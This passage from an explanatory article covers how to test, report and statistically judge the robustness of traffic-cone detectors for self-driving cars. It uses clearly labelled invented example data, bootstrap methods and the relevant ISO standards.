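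To separate the possible faults, Waymo could replay the recorded drives in simulation with the true positions of the cones, the same kind of check as for the Berkeley crash. If the simulated car then stays out of the lane, engineers could alter the light, the background or the position of one cone in the original images to see whether a small change restores detection.

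## Reporting the results

A good test report lets another engineer repeat the test and lets any reader judge how broadly its conclusion applies. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell et al., 2023) describes two journal editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 machine-learning papers and succeeded with only seven, even with the authors' help. It provides a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposes a shorter format, a one- or two-page description of a trained network and its results. A report on a cone test can borrow from both the checklist and the model card.

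### What another engineer needs

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Version of the weights and code, and the precision of the arithmetic | Rounding a network's numbers to suit a car's computer can change its output |
| Training data | Datasets, number of labelled cones, cone colours and designs | A detector that has seen only orange cones may miss lime-green ones |
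| Sensors | Type, resolution, focal length, height and tilt | They determine how many pixels or lidar points a cone gets |
| Scoring | Confidence threshold, duplicate-removal limit, rule for matching boxes to cones | A lenient rule can accept a cone in the wrong lane |
| Perturbations | Each property, its range and its unit, and whether the cone, the camera or the image moves | A range of ±0.25 means nothing without a unit |
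| Sampling | Grid, random, Halton or directed search, with the random seeds | Failures from a directed search don't give a failure rate |
| Independent scenes | Number of separate drives or places, as well as the number of images | A thousand images may come from ten drives |
| Exclusions | Which scenes the team left out, and why | Leaving out hidden or distant cones raises the score |

A random seed is the starting number for a random number generator. Another team can usually reproduce the same scenes with the same seed and software.

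### Results that belong together

A report should give the unperturbed recall as well as the average change, because a fall of 5 percentage points more than triples the number of missed cones for a detector that starts at 98%, but raises it by only an eighth for one that starts at 60%. It should also count lost and gained cones separately. If a perturbation makes a detector miss 20 cones it had found and find 20 it had missed, recall stays the same even though 40 results changed.

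The worst case shows how badly the detector can fail, but it is only informative when reported with the number of attempts, because a longer search tends to find a worse case. The gap between best and worst AP under image shifts also grew with a longer search. The share of scenes in which the detector fails shows whether the problem is widespread among the scenes tested. The team has to define failure before calculating this share, for example as a missed cone or a distance error above 10%.

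The report should also give signed distance errors for the cones found both times, and break every result down by distance.

### Losses that an average hides

Suppose a team tests 1,000 cones in sunshine and then renders the same scenes under cloud. These results are invented:

| Cones | Number | Found in sunshine | Found under cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, within 20 m | 600 | 570 (95%) | 588 (98%) |
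| Orange, 20 to 30 m | 250 | 215 (86%) | 217 (87%) |
| Lime-green, within 20 m | 100 | 90 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| Lime-green, 20 to 30 m | 50 | 35 (70%) | 15 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 910 (91%) | 910 (91%) |

The detector now misses 35 of the 50 distant lime-green cones instead of 15, but overall recall stays at 91% because small gains on the common orange cones cancel the loss. Splitting the results by one property at a time shows only part of this loss. Recall falls from 83% to 70% for all lime-green cones and from 83% to 77% for all distant ones. Mitchell and colleagues had mainly groups of people in mind when they recommended reporting combinations of properties as well as single ones, but the same arithmetic applies to cones.

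Real detectors show the same problem. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied lidar car detectors that reject their most uncertain detections. A standard score for how well the uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones was 0.84 in clear weather and 0.86 in rain, where 1 is perfect. But with the same rejection limit, the average share of wrong detections among those accepted in a frame rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. The rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

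Splitting the data into too many groups also makes false findings more likely. If a team calculates 95% intervals for 20 groups and nothing has changed, about one group will still seem to change by chance. The team should choose its groups before the test and check any unexpected result on new scenes.

### Frames from the same drive

A detector that misses a cone in one frame will often miss it in the next, so counting each frame as a separate test makes the result look far more certain than it is.

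Take 20 invented drives past a cone, with 50 frames each. The detector finds the cone in every frame of 16 drives and in no frame of the other four, so its recall is 80%. Treating the 1,000 frames as independent gives a 95% interval of about 78% to 82%. But the test really contains only 20 results. The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can take this into account:

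1. Draw 20 drives at random from the original 20, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the frames of each drive drawn, and calculate the recall.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Sort the 2,000 results and remove the lowest and highest 2.5%.

If five of the 20 draws pick drives with a missed cone, the recall for that round is 75%. The final interval is 60% to 95%, seven times wider than the one based on frames.

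*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies this method to nuScenes, whose 6,019 labelled validation frames come from only 150 scenes. To compare an original and a perturbed version, the engineer should use the same drawn scenes for both, so that differences between easy and difficult scenes largely cancel out. *OccStress* (2025) does this in tests of networks that predict which space around a car will be occupied.

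The unit counted, frames or whole recordings, can determine whether a test is conclusive. Patel and Jung made 240 checks of whether a detector's share of wrong detections stayed below a set level after a change of distance, weather or dataset. Of these, 168 were conclusive when they counted frames, but only 5 were when they counted whole recordings. To show a share below 1%, they would have needed at least 299 independent recordings to choose the rejection limit and another 368 to test it.

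Even whole scenes may not be independent. Some nuScenes scenes are parts of one longer drive, with the same car, day and weather, so it is safer to resample whole drives. The bootstrap also does not measure chance differences between training runs. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding dangerous currents in beach videos, resamples its 71 test videos and separately retrains some of its networks with three seeds.

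### An example report

This report describes an imaginary detector, and all its numbers are invented.

**ConeFinder 2.1: effect of an orange car behind a cone**

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Detector | Camera only, 16-bit arithmetic, weights file 2.1.0 |
| Training data | 40,000 labelled cones, 97% of them orange, from daytime drives in two cities |
| Camera | 1,600 × 900 pixels, focal length 1,000 pixels, 1.5 m above the road, level |
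| Scoring | Threshold 0.3, duplicate-removal limit 0.5, match at an IoU of at least 0.5 |
| Perturbation | The car 5 m behind the cone changes from silver to orange, and nothing else changes |
| Scenes | 300 random simulated street locations in daylight, with one orange cone each and 100 scenes per distance band, seed 17 |
| Exclusions | Six scenes in which another object hid the cone, replaced before the test |
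| Limit, set in advance | Recall may fall by at most 5 points in each distance band |

| Result, silver car → orange car | 0 to 10 m | 10 to 20 m | 20 to 30 m | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones found | 99 → 99 | 97 → 93 | 89 → 75 | 285 → 267 |
| Cones lost and gained | 0 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 16 and 2 | 20 and 2 |
| Change in recall, in points (95% interval) | 0 (−3 to 0) | −4 (−8 to −1) | −14 (−22 to −6) | −6 (−9 to −3) |
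| Scenes with a missed cone or a distance error above 10% | 1 → 2 | 5 → 10 | 18 → 32 | 24 → 44 |
| Mean signed distance error, cones found both times | 0.0 → 0.0 m | +0.1 → −0.1 m | +0.3 → −0.6 m | +0.1 → −0.2 m |
| False cones after removing the real one | 0 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 2 → 8 | 2 → 11 |

In a separate directed search of 500 scenes, the worst case was a cone at 21 m whose score fell from 0.81 to 0.04. The results above do not include these scenes.

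In these simulated scenes, an orange car made ConeFinder 2.1 miss more orange cones at 20 to 30 m, and the drop in detection exceeded the limit. The drop was within the limit at distances up to 10 m, but the test was inconclusive between 10 and 20 m. The test did not cover real roads, darkness, other cone colours or the response of the car using the detector.

The conclusion comes from comparing each interval with the 5-point limit. At 20 to 30 m, the whole interval for the fall is above 5 points. At 10 to 20 m, the measured fall is only 4 points, but the interval extends to 8, so the data don't support calling this a pass. Patel and Jung use the same three outcomes in their tests.

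Within 10 m, the detector found the same 99 cones both times, so every bootstrap resample would show no change in recall and the interval would have zero width. That is too narrow for a sample of 100 scenes. The −3 in the table comes instead from 3 ÷ n, the approximate upper limit on the failure rate when n tests produce no failures.

The 6-point overall fall weights each distance band equally and comes from scenes with an orange car behind every cone, so it is not an estimate for any real road.

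### What the standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has three relevant sets of documents. The closest to a cone test is ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) is a technical report on existing methods, and Part 2 (ISO, 2023) is a standard on mathematical proofs. Part 3, on statistical tests, is still a draft. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute.

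In the December 2025 draft, ISO (2025) requires a team to:

- define the conditions in which the network will work and the perturbations it should withstand
- set a pass limit before the test and justify it
- test each perturbation separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations
- document how it selected, generated or altered the test data

The test data in the draft includes pairs that should differ only in the property under test, like the silver and orange cars. The draft also recommends checking the network again if moving it to new hardware changes its arithmetic. It leaves the pass limit to the team.

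ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any component breaking down, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a cone in front of an orange car. The first edition (ISO, 2022) is still the published version, though a second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to the Serbian institute. Patel and Jung explain that the standard requires manufacturers to evaluate how a system responds to conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour. A manufacturer can derive a target for the detector from the risk it accepts for the whole vehicle.

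ISO/PAS 8800 extends this approach to AI in production road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard. ISO (2024) explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to make its own safety case.

The first edition, published in December 2024, is already due for revision, according to ISO. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for two parts of a full standard, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements. A technical report on metrics may eventually be more useful for cone tests. Work on it began on 2 June 2026, according to *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

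None of these documents appears to set a numerical limit for cone detection. The draft of Part 3 sets no limit for any object, and both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 rely on a safety argument for the particular vehicle or project. A manufacturer that claims to follow them should therefore publish the limit it chose and its reasons.

### What driving companies publish

The detection results a driving company publishes can come from research detectors rather than the software in its cars. The paper on the nuScenes dataset, which came from the driverless-taxi developer nuTonomy, gives the average precision (AP) on cones for one camera detector and one lidar detector. Anyone can compare new detectors with these two on the same scenes, but the results don't measure how well any company's cars detect cones.

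Waymo's June 2026 recall report covers real cars on real roads, but it doesn't show how often they detect cones. Crash statistics wouldn't show this either, since a car can fail to detect a cone without hitting anything.

A company could publish most of the example report without revealing its network. Mitchell and colleagues allow model cards to leave out proprietary training techniques. The version number, test conditions, number of independent scenes and results by distance would be enough for an outsider to judge a claim about cone detection.
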